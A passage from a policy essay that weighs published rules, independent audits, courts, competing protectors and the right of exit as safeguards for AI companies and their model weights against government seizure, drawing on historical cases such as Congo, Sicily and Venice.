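Published rules have some support in theory. In the cereal model, the elite earned far more when it could commit to a tax rate before farmers planted. But the model assumes the elite keeps its commitment, and none of the historical studies tests whether rulers followed the rules they announced. AI companies' own rules are not encouraging. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, partly because companies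 often wrote that they "may consider" an important step instead of promising to take it.

Rules are more useful if an outsider can check whether people follow them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to inspect developers' security and safety practices, partly so that the public need not rely entirely on governments' expertise. They admit that the strictest audits, which could rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible. A government-run site would need similar inspectors, and the agency that runs it should not be able to appoint or dismiss them.

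The case for courts rests more on history than on statistics. Armed groups in Congo and the Mafia in Sicily flourished where courts hardly worked, but courts there would mainly have had to restrain private racketeers, which is easier than restraining the government. The concessions Tilly describes in Europe suggest that courts are strongest when the people who use them also have other ways to pressure the government. American courts did restrain the government in 2026, but often too slowly for an industry where a lead lasts a few months. A law could require a judge's approval before the government withdraws a model or uses weights in its custody against the owner's wishes, with an emergency exception that expires within days.

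Competition between protectors has the most mixed record. In Congo, the contest for coltan mines brought attacks on villages, and the rebels who lost Basile returned as robbers. Competition can help when a shared authority stops the rivals from fighting and producers can choose between them. For AI, this would mean several security firms, cloud companies or public agencies under the same law. A model's owner would probably be worse off if two governments could both demand access to the model. Brundage and colleagues also warn that companies may shop for favourable auditors, so competing protectors would need a common minimum standard.

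The right to leave has the best support, with theory and several kinds of evidence in its favor. These include the cereal model and studies of early states whose people had nowhere better to go. None of this proves that an easier exit makes a ruler gentler, since the studies more often measured how long rulers lasted or where states arose than how much rulers took.

Leaving is more complicated for an AI company than for a farmer, because the government protecting it may keep a copy of the weights. The company would need hardware that prevents copying, or at least an independent check that the government has deleted its copies. If the government still kept a copy, that model would lose most of its commercial lead within a few months. The company's staff would also need the right to leave, but strict security makes that harder, because a researcher who knows national secrets may not be free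 to work abroad or for a competitor.

If the AI researchers left, the government would lose the next model. Rulers in Venice and Holland, and apparently in early Mesopotamia, shared power with people whose help they needed. AI researchers have this kind of influence now but may not keep it. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. A government that held the weights and the chips would then need the company's researchers much less, and their threat to leave would no longer restrain it.
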